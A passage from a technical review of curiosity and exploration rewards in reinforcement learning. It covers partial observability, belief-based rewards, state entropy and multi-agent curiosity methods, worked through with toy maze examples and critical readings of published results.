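Every method except ROVER did worse than a random policy when learning from pixels. ROVER beat the random policy by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and CIC did equally well when learning from states. The maze is too easy to show how much ROVER would help where random movement fails. The low figures for RND concern only its final policy, so they do not contradict the wide exploration RND agents achieved during training in Montezuma's Revenge. All the environments were fully observable, and Pratticò and colleagues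 leave partial observability to future work.

### Which rewards train better models

An agent may explore to build a predictive model that it will later use for tasks. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) judged 24 intrinsic rewards by the models they produced. They call state coverage a useful proxy but argue that it does not determine what an agent should learn. All the agents were based on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. Task rewards did not influence exploration. The researchers then trained a separate policy for each task inside the finished model and used its score to measure how useful the model was.

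They sorted the rewards into three families:

- *Curiosity* rewards depend on prediction, as prediction error, disagreement and RND do.
- *Entropy* rewards favour observations that are rare in past experience, which encourages broad coverage.
- *Competency* rewards favour reliable, distinguishable effects of the agent's actions, as empowerment and DIAYN do.

Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, but no single reward was best everywhere. On 25 simulated control tasks, where the agents observed the state of the body directly, disagreement was among the best rewards, and many methods matched agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a survival game that the agents saw as images, the best method reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task. Plain prediction error did especially well there, while many of the entropy and competency rewards were no better than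 random exploration. Making a stone pickaxe in Craftax requires completing earlier steps in the right order, so seeing many different situations is not enough to make one.

The ranking of the method families is less secure than it appears, because the summary comparing them across six settings uses only the best four methods from each family, chosen using the same data. This selection helped curiosity, which had nine methods to choose from, while entropy had four. When agents attempt a task without practice, however, curiosity also does better in comparisons that include every method.

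The researchers also measured how much each reward helped when agents later trained on a task. For nine combinations of environment, input and model type, they calculated the gain over training from scratch as a percentage of the score of an agent fully trained on the task.

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL (distances between learned features) | Entropy | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up (RND times novelty within the episode) | Curiosity | 23.8% |
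| RND | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| CIG (disagreement without repetition) | Curiosity | 10.7% |
| A variant of APT | Entropy | −1.7% |

The best and worst of these eight are both entropy rewards, so how a method estimates rarity matters more here than its family. More elaborate rewards did not reliably beat simple ones. Never Give Up had the largest effect in Craftax, where agents pretrained with it scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice. Agents trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8. However, pretraining took 5 million steps, so it reduces total training only if several tasks share the same pretrained model.

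CIG's place in the table is surprising, because it did much better in the experiments that introduced it. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) starts from the disagreement between predictive models and subtracts the part that earlier steps of the same planned route would already resolve. Plain disagreement gives the full reward each time a planned route returns to the same uncertain corridor. In a grid world of seven rooms, CIG agents solved the task about ten times as often as agents rewarded for plain disagreement, although both used the same predictive models. Keller and colleagues used a newer version of Dreamer, their own adaptation of CIG and a different measure of success, any of which could explain the reversal.

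### When broad coverage helps

Coverage is most useful when most differences between states matter for the task. In a grid world where the agent must move obstacles, Joseph and colleagues found that APT, which favours wide coverage, solved the task roughly twice as often as CIG. When they added a distractor whose random pictures depended on the agent's actions, APT explored the pictures instead and almost never succeeded, while the disagreement-based methods still solved tasks. Across their grid worlds, the entropy of an agent's visits did not predict its success.

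In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz et al. (2024) also found no universally best reward in their simulations. They compared six rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, on how much of an environment the agent explored, how accurate its model became and how evenly it spread its visits. The ranking depended on both the environment and the measure.

*An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (Nedergaard, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for coverage. It requires that a reward depend on the agent's information about its environment and not on how the agent represents it. Together with a condition on how that information may change, this leaves only rewards based on how often the agent occupies each state. These include state entropy, but an agent that maximises state entropy learns nothing in Viteri and colleagues' three-state example. The results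 are compatible because Nedergaard restricts the form of the reward, while Viteri and colleagues examine what the reward-maximising policy learns.

Suppose that the agents in the six-room maze know everything about it except which room holds the prize. If they find rooms 1 to 5 empty, they know that the prize is in room 6, so a coverage of 5/6 gives them complete knowledge. If a notice in room 1 named the right room, a coverage of 1/6 would be enough. An agent rewarded for coverage would ignore the notice and search every room, while an agent rewarded for information gain would read it and have nothing left to learn. But an agent must still walk to the prize to win it, and information gain alone gives it no reason to go.

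## What changes when an agent sees only part of its surroundings

Curiosity rewards are designed on the assumption that a new observation means a new place and that a prediction error that never shrinks means randomness. Both assumptions are safe only when an observation reveals the full state. With a partial view, a room the agent has never entered can look exactly like one it knows, so the agent receives too little reward there. An event with a regular cause can also look random because the cause is out of view. The agent then either fixates on the event or gives up on something it could have learned.

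### Rooms that look alike

Suppose that rooms 2 and 4 of the six-room maze look identical and that the predictive model receives only the current observation. To this model, the first visit to room 4 is simply another visit to room 2. An agent that enters the first five rooms in turn then gets these rewards for prediction error:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
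| All rooms look different | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Rooms 2 and 4 look alike | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The new room gives a reward of 4 instead of 8, and after three visits to room 2 it would give only 1. The lower reward matters most for an agent that is already stuck at the flickering wall in room 3. By then it has entered room 2 twice, so if it moves into room 4 by chance, it gets a reward of 2 and goes back to the flicker, which gives 5. Count bonuses and RND have the same problem when they are computed from observations.

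If rooms 2 and 4 are identical, a model that has learned room 2 has also learned room 4, so the low reward accurately reflects how little is left to learn. The reward is still a poor guide to coverage, because an agent has to enter room 4 to find out whether the prize is there.

### Regular events that look random

Suppose a lamp in the maze repeats a fixed cycle of on, on, off, off. From one frame to the next, it stays the same half the time and switches half the time, so a model that sees only the current frame can do no better than predict 0.5. Its squared error stays at 0.25, the same as for the lamp that switches at random. A reward for prediction error keeps drawing the agent back. A reward for learning progress drops to zero, so the agent abandons the lamp, even though the last two frames are enough to predict it perfectly.

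Rooms that look alike can cause this error too. If the same kind of door leads to a red cupboard in room 2 and a green one in room 4, the model gets the same input with two different outcomes, so its error never disappears. The agent then gets too little reward for visiting room 4 when it is new and too much when it is familiar.

### Memory and beliefs

The simplest remedy is a recurrent memory like BYOL-Explore's, which the network updates at every step from the new observation and the last action. The network needs to remember only one earlier frame to predict the cyclic lamp, but it must remember how far along the corridor the agent has come to tell room 2 from room 4. The policy needs this memory, and so does the predictive model, because the reward comes from the model.

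A model with memory may still fail to distinguish places that look alike. Training favours whatever improves predictions, so if nothing the agent observes later depends on which of the two rooms it was in, training does not push the network to tell them apart. *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (Malekzadeh and Plataniotis, 2022) also points out that recurrent memories become impractical over long horizons and are sensitive to their training settings.

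Another approach is to compute a *belief*, which gives each possible state a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed. If the old belief is b, and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new belief is

$$b'(s) = \frac{O(o \mid s)\sum_{s'} T(s \mid s', a)\, b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'')\sum_{s'} T(s'' \mid s', a)\, b(s')}$$

The sum over s′ gives the probability that the action took the agent to each state s, O(o | s) puts more weight on states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

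An agent with a belief can receive a reward for the change in it, instead of for the error on the raw observation. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief q from the forecast p:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

Take an agent that knows the maze but not which room it is in.

| What happens | Forecast | New belief | Reward in bits |
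|---|---|---|---|
| It sees the view that rooms 2 and 4 share | 1/6 for each room | 1/2 each for rooms 2 and 4 | 1.58 |
| It moves one room further and sees the flicker | 1/2 each for rooms 3 and 5 | 1 for room 3 | 1 |
| The wall shows another random pattern | 1 for room 3 | 1 for room 3 | 0 |

The total is 2.58 bits, the agent's initial uncertainty about its position. From then on the agent gets no reward from the flicker, although the prediction error is still 5 on every step.

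In an unfamiliar environment, the agent does not know which states exist, so it has to learn a substitute for them. *Sequential Generative Exploration Model for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that builds a belief from the sequence of past observations and actions, uses it to predict several steps ahead, and rewards the agent for prediction errors. This helps with events that only look random, but truly random events still produce an error that never shrinks. Yin and colleagues report much faster learning than with several other exploration methods in the 3-D games ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab.

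### Hidden-state curiosity

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, reward the change in a learned belief. Their predictive model works as follows:

1. From its memory and the agent's last action, the model forecasts the hidden state. The forecast p is a normal distribution for each of 32 numbers.
2. When the observation arrives, the model uses it to compute a revised distribution q.
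3. The reward is the KL divergence of q from p, limited to at most 1.
4. The model draws a hidden state from q and updates its memory.
5. Training teaches the model to predict the *next* observation, with a small penalty on the divergence between q and p.

If the mean of one of the 32 numbers moves by one standard deviation and its spread stays the same, that number adds 0.5 to the reward (with natural logarithms).

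The last step removes the noise. If a wall takes a new random colour at every step, its current colour does not help predict the next one. Recording the colour in the hidden state would add to the penalty without improving anything, so training pushes the model to leave it out. The revised distribution then matches the forecast, and the reward disappears.

Tinker and colleagues tested this in simulated T-shaped mazes, where an agent saw an 8 × 8 image of colours and distances. They trained 360 agents of each of six types. One type had no intrinsic reward. The others had a bonus for varied actions, prediction-error curiosity, hidden-state curiosity, or the bonus combined with either form of curiosity. All six used the same networks, including the recurrent predictive model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward.

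In the first maze, a nearby exit gave a reward of 1, while a distant exit behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. Each agent trained for 500 episodes, and the researchers counted how often it took the better exit in the last ten. In a second version, walls near the worse exit changed colour at random on every step. This significantly reduced the success of agents rewarded for prediction error, with or without the bonus for varied actions, and some of these agents circled in front of the walls. Agents with hidden-state curiosity lost no performance, either here or in a series of three growing mazes in which the correct exit kept changing sides. The changing walls hurt the plain prediction-error agents in all three of those mazes.

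Without the changing walls, both forms of curiosity worked best when combined with the bonus for varied actions, so the advantage of hidden-state curiosity is its resistance to noise. Tinker and colleagues found their settings through extensive trial and error and warn that the reward and the penalty can be hard to balance.

The random walls were also an easy kind of noise, because each colour was irrelevant to everything that followed. Suppose instead that a lamp stays as it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Its current state now helps to predict the next one, so a good model must record it. The forecast gives 0.9 to the more likely state, and the observation then settles the matter. The expected KL divergence is

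$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

on every step, forever, even for an agent that knows exactly how the lamp works. A reward for changes in beliefs about the *current state* can therefore still attract an agent to randomness. Information gain about *how the world works* falls to zero here, because the agent has nothing left to learn about the lamp's rule.

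The model's training target also matters. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) uses a similar belief-change reward for a simulated vehicle that scans its surroundings with a laser. Its model is trained to reconstruct the *current* scan, which favors encoding noise that a model trained only to predict the next observation could drop. The system needed 90% fewer interactions with its environment than the standard SAC algorithm. However, most of its training took place inside the learned model, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the curiosity reward.

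### Spreading observations and spreading visits

State-entropy rewards face the same two errors. An agent with a partial view can calculate the entropy of its observations, but a searching team needs its visits to spread over the true states. If S is the state and X the observation, the two entropies are related by

$$H(S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S) + H(S \mid X)$$

H(X | S) is the randomness left in the observation when the state is known, as with the flickering wall. H(S | X) is the uncertainty left about the state when the observation is known, as with look-alike rooms. Noise makes observation entropy overestimate state entropy, and look-alike places make it underestimate state entropy.

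The table shows both effects in the six-room maze. In the top two rows, rooms 2 and 4 look alike and nothing flickers. In the bottom two rows, all rooms look different, but the wall in room 3 shows one of 16 random patterns at each step.

| Noise or look-alikes | Share of visits | Observation entropy | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike rooms | 1/5 each to rooms 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
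| Look-alike rooms | 1/5 each to rooms 1, 3, 5 and 6, 1/10 each to rooms 2 and 4 | 2.32 bits | 2.52 bits |
| Flicker | 1/6 to each room | 3.25 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Flicker | 16/21 to room 3, 1/21 to each other room | 4.39 bits | 1.34 bits |

When rooms look alike, an agent that maximises observation entropy has no reason to prefer the second row to the first, so it may never enter room 4. Its state entropy is still at least as high as its observation entropy. The flicker harms coverage more, because maximising observation entropy requires the agent to spend 76% of its time in room 3.

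*The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) proves that state entropy is at least H(X) − H(X | S), where X is the observation and S is the state. Maximising observation entropy is therefore reasonable when observations contain little noise, but the guarantee can be useless if many places look alike. If all states produce the same observation, observation entropy is zero for every policy, so an agent that never moves scores as well as any other.

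Experiments in small grid worlds, with 16 runs per setting, compared maximising observation entropy with an algorithm that could see the true states. Maximising observation entropy came close to that algorithm's performance when observations were only slightly noisy, but fell far short when they were noisier. In a third world, one part gave almost random observations and another gave reliable ones. There, a penalty on unreliable observations narrowed the gap, but it required the agent to know how its sensors behave.

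A companion paper, *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024), uses the example of a rescue robot that must cover unknown ground to find an injured person. The robot can get varied observations by turning its camera in every direction, without covering any ground. The paper's method therefore samples states from the agent's belief at each step and maximises the entropy of these *believed states*.

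This rewards the agent for staying uncertain. If it starts without knowing which of the six rooms it is in and never looks around, its belief stays at 1/6 for each room. Over a long run, the believed states have an entropy of about 2.58 bits, the maximum for six rooms, although the agent has not moved. Zamboni and colleagues call this hallucination. Their remedy subtracts the entropy of the belief, so the agent gains from spreading its visits only if it also keeps track of where it is.

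The tests used grids of 25 or 36 cells, some of them with four identical rooms. Depending on the test, the agent observed a noisy position, the number of its room, or only whether it was in the left or right half. All the methods did equally well in the easiest setting. As observations got worse, training on observation entropy worked less well, while the belief-based methods still performed well. The belief-based method with the penalty always beat the one without it, and it performed better when the researchers added errors to the beliefs. Training on the entropy of the true states gave the best results in most cases, and a simulator can provide those states even if the finished policy never receives them.

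### GeoExplorer and the value of an ablation

*GeoExplorer* (Mi, Béchaz and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the clearest tests of curiosity in navigation with a partial view. A simulated drone flies over an aerial photograph divided into a 5 × 5 grid and sees only the square below it. It receives a picture or description of a target four to eight moves from its starting point and has ten moves to find it.

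The agent uses a language model with seven billion parameters to take its history into account. The model is fine-tuned on sequences of squares and moves to predict the best move and the features of the next square. A small policy network then trains with PPO on top of it. The curiosity reward is the squared error of the predicted features, with a weight β of 0.25. The task reward is dense. During training, the agent receives 1 for a move towards the target, −1 for a move away from it or back to a visited square, and 2 for reaching it.

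The table shows the share of test searches that succeeded, by distance from start to target, on the dataset used for training.

| Next-square prediction | Curiosity weight β | 4 moves | 5 moves | 6 moves | 7 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 0 | 40.9% | 50.6% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| Not trained | 0.25 | 38.9% | 49.4% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Trained | 0 | 39.8% | 49.4% | 76.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
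| Trained | 0.25 | 43.2% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| Trained | 1 | 39.9% | 49.8% | 75.4% | 90.3% | 93.5% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the curiosity reward, so comparing them isolates its effect. Curiosity raised success by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by more on long searches than on short ones. But Mi and colleagues compared the weights on the same test set, which favours the best one. With a weight of 0.5 or 1, the average gain is only about 2.5 points, and on the shorter searches it mostly disappears.

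Curiosity also helped when the model had not been trained to predict the next square. Although its predictions were inaccurate, the reward based on them raised success by 3.6 points on average and by 12.9 points at a distance of eight. Part of the benefit may therefore come from adding any reward that varies from square to square, as in the experiment by Mahankali and colleagues with random functions. GeoExplorer's ablations do not include a random reward, which could settle this.

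The long searches are also easier than they seem. On a 5 × 5 grid, only opposite corners are eight moves apart, so an agent that crosses the grid will find the target. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of possible routes probably explains why success rises with distance. They later retrained their agent and the best earlier method on a 10 × 10 grid, and their agent still did better at every distance. However, the two differ in their predictive models as well as their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

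### Cameras, maps and physical robots

Earlier work on robot exploration often compared curiosity with rewards based on a map or visit counts. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) compares prediction error with three other rewards, all computed from the robot's visual sensors. The first rewards the robot for the area it sees or the landmarks it reaches. *Anticipation* rewards it for accurately predicting a map, including areas hidden from view, and *impact* rewards it for how much an action changes its representation of its surroundings.

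If the reward depends only on how much each move changes the state, a robot can collect it by repeating a cycle of moves that explores little, so the method reduces the reward as the robot revisits a state. If it counts visits by observation, places that look alike share a count, and the robot can receive a reduced reward for reaching a new place. Counting visits on a map avoids this as long as the robot knows its own position.

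Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, use a map in this way for a quadrotor with a movable camera. The policy has a recurrent memory and sees a depth image and a 2.1-metre cube of its surroundings. During training in simulation, it can receive a reward for each small cube of space it observes for the first time. These cubes are tracked on a complete map that the policy never sees. Two identical rooms occupy different parts of that map, so the policy can earn the full reward in both. In simulation, adding this reward widened exploration without making the drone worse at reaching its goals. Malczyk and colleagues also flew a trained policy on a real quadrotor, but the reward measures coverage, not predictive uncertainty, so neither test is evidence for curiosity.

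*COOL* (2026) tested a curiosity-driven agent on a physical robot. A four-legged Spot robot spent 4.5 hours exploring a kitchen and three offices to learn which objects belonged to whom, choosing when to change rooms. It spent more time in rooms where it had observed people, which was useful because the robot needs to see people using objects to learn who owns them. But a robot attracted to unpredictable movement would behave the same way, and there was no comparison run without curiosity to separate the two explanations.

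The comparisons with other strategies used 15 synthetic office logs, in which the agent had to detect changes. In the largest offices, with 24 rooms, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed changes and false alarms, was 85.4%, compared with 78.1% for the best alternative. The advantage came from deciding when to move under a limited movement budget, rather than where to go.

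## Giving each team member its own curiosity

The simplest way to make a team curious is to give each agent its own Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a set of networks that rewards the agent for errors in predicting features of its next observation. Each agent adds this reward to the task reward. No module needs data from teammates, and computation grows linearly with team size. But the reward doesn't account for what teammates have already explored, and it can encourage an agent to watch teammates whose behavior it can't predict.

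### Separate modules in a chase

Li and Gajane (2023), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave such modules to all four agents in a simulated chase, where three predators pursue a faster prey around two obstacles. Each agent sees only what lies within 0.5 units of it, in an area two units wide. A predator earns 10 for each catch, and the prey loses 10 each time it is caught or leaves the area, so only the predators have a reason to cooperate. The learning algorithm, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), trains a separate critic for each agent on all agents' data, so each agent can have its own reward.

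The study aimed to fix a weakness of curiosity rewards called *detachment*. An agent that has used up the rewards along a route has no reason to follow it again, even if unexplored territory begins at the far end. Its method, I-Go-Explore, adds a phase at the end of each episode in which every agent returns to a state it has stored and explores from there for a fixed number of steps.

After 500 training episodes, the prey averaged −269 with this phase and −787 with curiosity modules alone. The predators, which are the team, did worse with it, averaging 8.9 each instead of 16.8. The prey's improvement may have little to do with evading them. With curiosity modules alone, the three predators' scores amount to about five catches in total, for which the prey would have lost about 50 points. If the averages cover the same episodes, most of the prey's losses came from leaving the area.

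Shortening the extra phase from 50 steps to 10 raised the average score to −143 for the prey and 14.1 for the predators, but the predators still scored higher with curiosity modules alone. In 20-step episodes, both sides did better without the extra phase.

Every agent in these experiments had a curiosity module, so the results compare two ways of using the modules and can't show whether curiosity helped the predators. Li and Gajane also do not state how many training runs they averaged over.

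### A room that pays twice

In the six-room maze, separate curiosity modules lead agents to repeat each other's exploration. Suppose agent A has visited rooms 1 and 2 three times each. Its model's error in each room has fallen from 8 to 1, so another visit would give A a reward of only 1. Agent B then enters the maze for the first time. If B has its own model, that model has not been trained on room 1, so B receives a reward of 8 there, the same as in a room neither agent has visited.

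If B copies A's six visits, it earns 8 + 4 + 2 in each of the two rooms, or 28 in total. It also earns 28 if it spends those visits on rooms 4 and 5 instead, even though this raises team coverage from 2/6 to 4/6. With one shared model, B would earn only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 in each room by copying A, or 3.5 in total, but it would still earn 28 in rooms 4 and 5.

Whether this repetition is wasteful depends on the task. One agent is enough to collect the prize in room 6. But if the door to the prize opened only when both agents stood in the room, each would have to find its own way there. A reward that disappeared for B because A had already visited the room would then hurt the team.

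### Teammates as a source of error

A teammate in view is part of an agent's observation, so the agent's model has to predict what the teammate will do. Suppose a teammate moves one unit up, down, left or right, or stays put, each with probability 1/5. An agent that doesn't know which action the teammate has chosen can do no better than predict that the teammate will stay. This prediction is one unit off in four cases out of five, so the mean squared error is 0.8 per step. With three such teammates in view, the total is 2.4. This is a noise floor like the one in the flickering room, except that it moves with the teammates.

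Teammates that are still learning cause a different kind of error. Suppose a teammate always moves right and the agent's model has learned to predict this. If the teammate starts moving up instead, the prediction is off by one unit along each axis, and the squared error jumps from 0 to 2. More data would remove this error, so it is epistemic, but it returns whenever the teammate's policy changes. Rewarding learning progress does not solve the problem, because the model improves after each change.

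The two difficulties can reinforce each other. An agent that watches a teammate move unpredictably around room 1 gets a steady reward for staying there, even though the teammate is already searching that room.

The inverse model in a curiosity module may filter out some of this, because a teammate's independent movements do not help it identify the agent's own action. But an encoder that leaves out teammates also gives the agent no curiosity reward for situations that need them, such as two agents standing on two switches at once.

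In *Wonder Wins Ways*, Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) looked for signs of distraction in Balance, a simulated task in which a team moves an object to a goal. They trained MAPPO teams of different sizes with a curiosity reward from either Dynamic Bottleneck, a single-agent method that ignores teammates' intentions, or CERMIC, their own method, which models those intentions.

| Contribution per agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents |
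|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bottleneck | 12.3 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| CERMIC | 14.4 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 17.3 |

Pan and colleagues attribute the decline in the first row to agents distracting one another, but the evidence for this is thin. The contribution per agent rises from two agents to four before it falls, and it ends almost where it began. The figures for four agents are also close to the team's score in the main experiments divided by four, so the measure is probably just the team's score divided by the number of agents. That average can fall for many reasons, including crowding, and a row for MAPPO without curiosity would have helped to separate these causes.

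### Adding the team's prediction error

Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives*, reward each agent for novelty to itself and novelty to the team. Each agent n has a predictive network with two outputs, or heads. The first head predicts the agent's own next observation $o^n_{t+1}$ from its current observation and action. The second predicts the next joint observation $\mathbf{o}_{t+1}$ and also receives the observations and actions of all teammates. The intrinsic reward is the sum of the two errors:

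$$i^n_t = \lVert \hat o^n_{t+1} - o^n_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{\mathbf{o}}^n_{t+1} - \mathbf{o}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The second head receives the teammates' actions, so teammates' random choices don't add to its error. In the example with the randomly moving teammate, the error of 0.8 would fall to zero. The first head does not receive those actions, so its part of the reward still attracts the agent to unpredictable teammates.

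To see what the sum does in the maze, suppose the second head learns a room from either agent's visits, and we count only B's part of the joint observation. A has already learned room 1, and B is about to visit one of three rooms for the first time.

| Room | Error on B's own observation | Joint error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, which A has learned | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3, with the flickering wall | 5 | 5 | 10 |
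| 4, which neither agent has entered | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The summed reward is now highest for the room that is new to both agents. But it is still 9 for a room that A has already learned, and the flicker gives 10 on every visit, twice as much as before. Once B has seen the new rooms, room 3 is as attractive as before.

The joint error also includes a part due to A. If A enters a new room while B stands still, B's reward rises by 8. This is the *credit assignment* problem, the difficulty of working out how much each member contributed to a team's reward. Delos Reyes and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the individual error in the sum.

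The test environment is a small two-dimensional world where agents must reach landmarks. Each agent observes the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The team gets an extrinsic reward only when all agents are close to their assigned landmarks at the same time. In one version, every agent must reach the same distant landmark, and in the other, the team must split up between two landmarks at opposite ends. The agents learn with COMA, an actor-critic method whose central critic compares each agent's action with the other actions that agent could have taken.

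The table gives the average score, scaled so that higher is better, over ten training runs with two agents and five with four.

| Intrinsic reward | Same landmark, 2 agents | Same landmark, 4 agents | Different landmarks, 2 agents | Different landmarks, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Own error | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Joint error from one shared module | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
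| Smallest of the agents' errors | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Own error plus joint error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The sum raised the score by 0.27 to 0.37 over COMA without curiosity and was the best or joint best reward in every column. Separate modules worked well when all agents had to go to the same place, where the task requires repeating a teammate's route. When the team had to split up, separate modules helped little with two agents and hurt performance with four.

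Using the smallest of the agents' errors as the reward has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It rewards an agent only for what is new to the whole team, so in the maze B would get a reward of 1 for room 1. That helped when the agents had to go to different landmarks. With four agents and one landmark, the team never succeeded, perhaps because the first agent to learn the area around the landmark removed the reward for the other three.

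The gains are less certain with four agents because the margins of error are wide. For different landmarks, the sum scored 0.66 ± 0.25 and COMA alone scored 0.31 ± 0.28, so the ranges overlap.

Delos Reyes and colleagues also ran ablations on the two-agent tasks. Replacing the two-headed network with separate networks for the two errors lowered the score on the same-landmark task from 0.89 to 0.72. On the different-landmarks task, separate networks scored 0.63, but the size of the drop is unclear because they report the full method's score as 0.82 in one comparison and 0.68 in the other. If 0.68 is right, the two-headed network made little difference on this task, and the smallest-error reward, at 0.76, did better than the full method.

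An agent rewarded only for its error in predicting its own observation scored 0.80 at the same landmark with a one-headed network, but 0.42 with a two-headed one. Both used the same reward formula, so either the additional prediction task changed how the errors behave, or results vary a great deal between sets of runs.

The networks predict observations directly, because the full Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned too slowly and the observations were already short lists of positions. The tests show that it matters which errors the reward includes. None of them included a source of random noise or agents with a random reward, so they don't show how the method behaves near something unpredictable.

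### Predicting values instead of observations

*Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues against predicting either the team's joint observations or each agent's own observations. The interactions that matter are rare among the many possible joint observations. A single agent's observations are more manageable, but they reveal too little about the team to guide coordination.

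Their method, EMC, predicts *Q-values* instead. An agent's Q-values are estimates, one for each action, of the return to expect from taking that action after a given history. EMC builds on *value factorisation*, which represents the value of the team's joint action as a combination of the agents' individual Q-values. In the simplest form, the team's value is their sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

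where $\tau_i$ is agent i's history and $a_i$ its action. Training fits $Q_{\text{tot}}$ to the team's reward, so each agent's Q-values also depend on what its teammates do. Apart from a term that cancels out across the team, the fit gives

$$Q_i(\tau_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{teammates}}[y] - \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[y]$$

Here y is the estimated team return. The first average is over the teammates' actions when agent i had this history and took this action, and the second is over everyone's actions.

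Suppose two agents each have a button, and the team earns 1 only if both press at the same moment. In the data so far, each agent presses half the time. If agent 1 presses, the team earns 0.5 on average, and the overall average is 0.25. Agent 1's Q-value is therefore 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 for pressing and 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 for waiting. Now its teammate starts to press 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.6 for pressing and −0.2 for waiting. Nothing about agent 1's own observations or actions has changed, but its Q-values have moved, and a network trained to predict the old ones is now wrong by

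$$\sqrt{(0.6 - 0.375)^2 + (-0.2 + 0.125)^2} \approx 0.24$$

EMC turns this error into a reward as follows:

1. One set of networks learns the individual Q-values $Q_i^{\text{ext}}$ from the extrinsic reward alone, with the team's value as their sum.
2. A predictor $\widetilde{Q}_i$ for each agent learns to match a slowly updated copy of those Q-values.
3. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the two, averaged over the N agents:

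$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \widetilde{Q}_i(\tau_i, \cdot) - Q_i^{\text{ext}}(\tau_i, \cdot) \right\rVert_2$$

4. A separate set of networks, which chooses the actions, learns from the extrinsic reward plus β times this intrinsic reward.

The curiosity comes from individual predictions, but the whole team receives a single reward. The reward therefore does not directly show agents which of them found something new.

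Predicting Q-values has an advantage in a noisy place. The pattern on the flickering wall does not affect the prize, so the correct Q-values in room 3 are the same for every pattern, and the predictor can learn them. But until someone finds the prize, every extrinsic reward is zero, and so are the correct Q-values everywhere. At first the networks' random starting weights make the Q-values differ from room to room, so the prediction error works somewhat like RND's. As training pushes the Q-values towards zero, the error should fade even for rooms that nobody has entered. EMC's curiosity is therefore likely to be most useful after the team has found some reward, and weakest before then, which is when researchers intended curiosity rewards to help.

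Zheng and colleagues tested EMC in small games, including a grid world that requires coordinated exploration, and in a StarCraft II benchmark where a team of units fights battles. They report that EMC significantly outperformed the leading methods at the time on the difficult battles. Neither setting is designed to test how well a method resists random noise.

EMC also has an *episodic memory*, which stores the best return so far from each state the team has visited and trains the team's value estimate towards that return. This helps the team repeat a success after a single lucky episode. EMC's lead over other methods comes from the curiosity reward and the memory together, and the memory could help even if the team explored at random.

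### Modelling what teammates intend

CERMIC, the method of Pan and colleagues, treats a teammate's behaviour as something to understand, not as noise to ignore. It works without communication between agents, and each agent uses only what it can see:

1. An encoder turns the agent's observation into a state $s_t$, a short list of numbers.
2. When a small network detects other agents in view, the algorithm updates a graph. Each node holds an estimate of one agent's state, and each edge holds the relative position of two agents. Another network summarises the graph as a context f, which stands for what the others seem to intend.
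3. The module compresses the current state and the agent's action $a_t$ into a random code $x_t$. It trains the code to predict the next state while keeping as little as possible about the current one.
4. The context f adjusts how much the code is estimated to keep, and a reliability weight γ scales that adjustment.

The third step maximises

$$I(X_t; S_{t+1}) - \alpha\, I(X_t; [S_t, A_t])$$

where I is the information that two quantities share and α sets how strongly to compress. The compression should filter out random patterns, much as training does in the hidden-state method that Tinker and colleagues tested.

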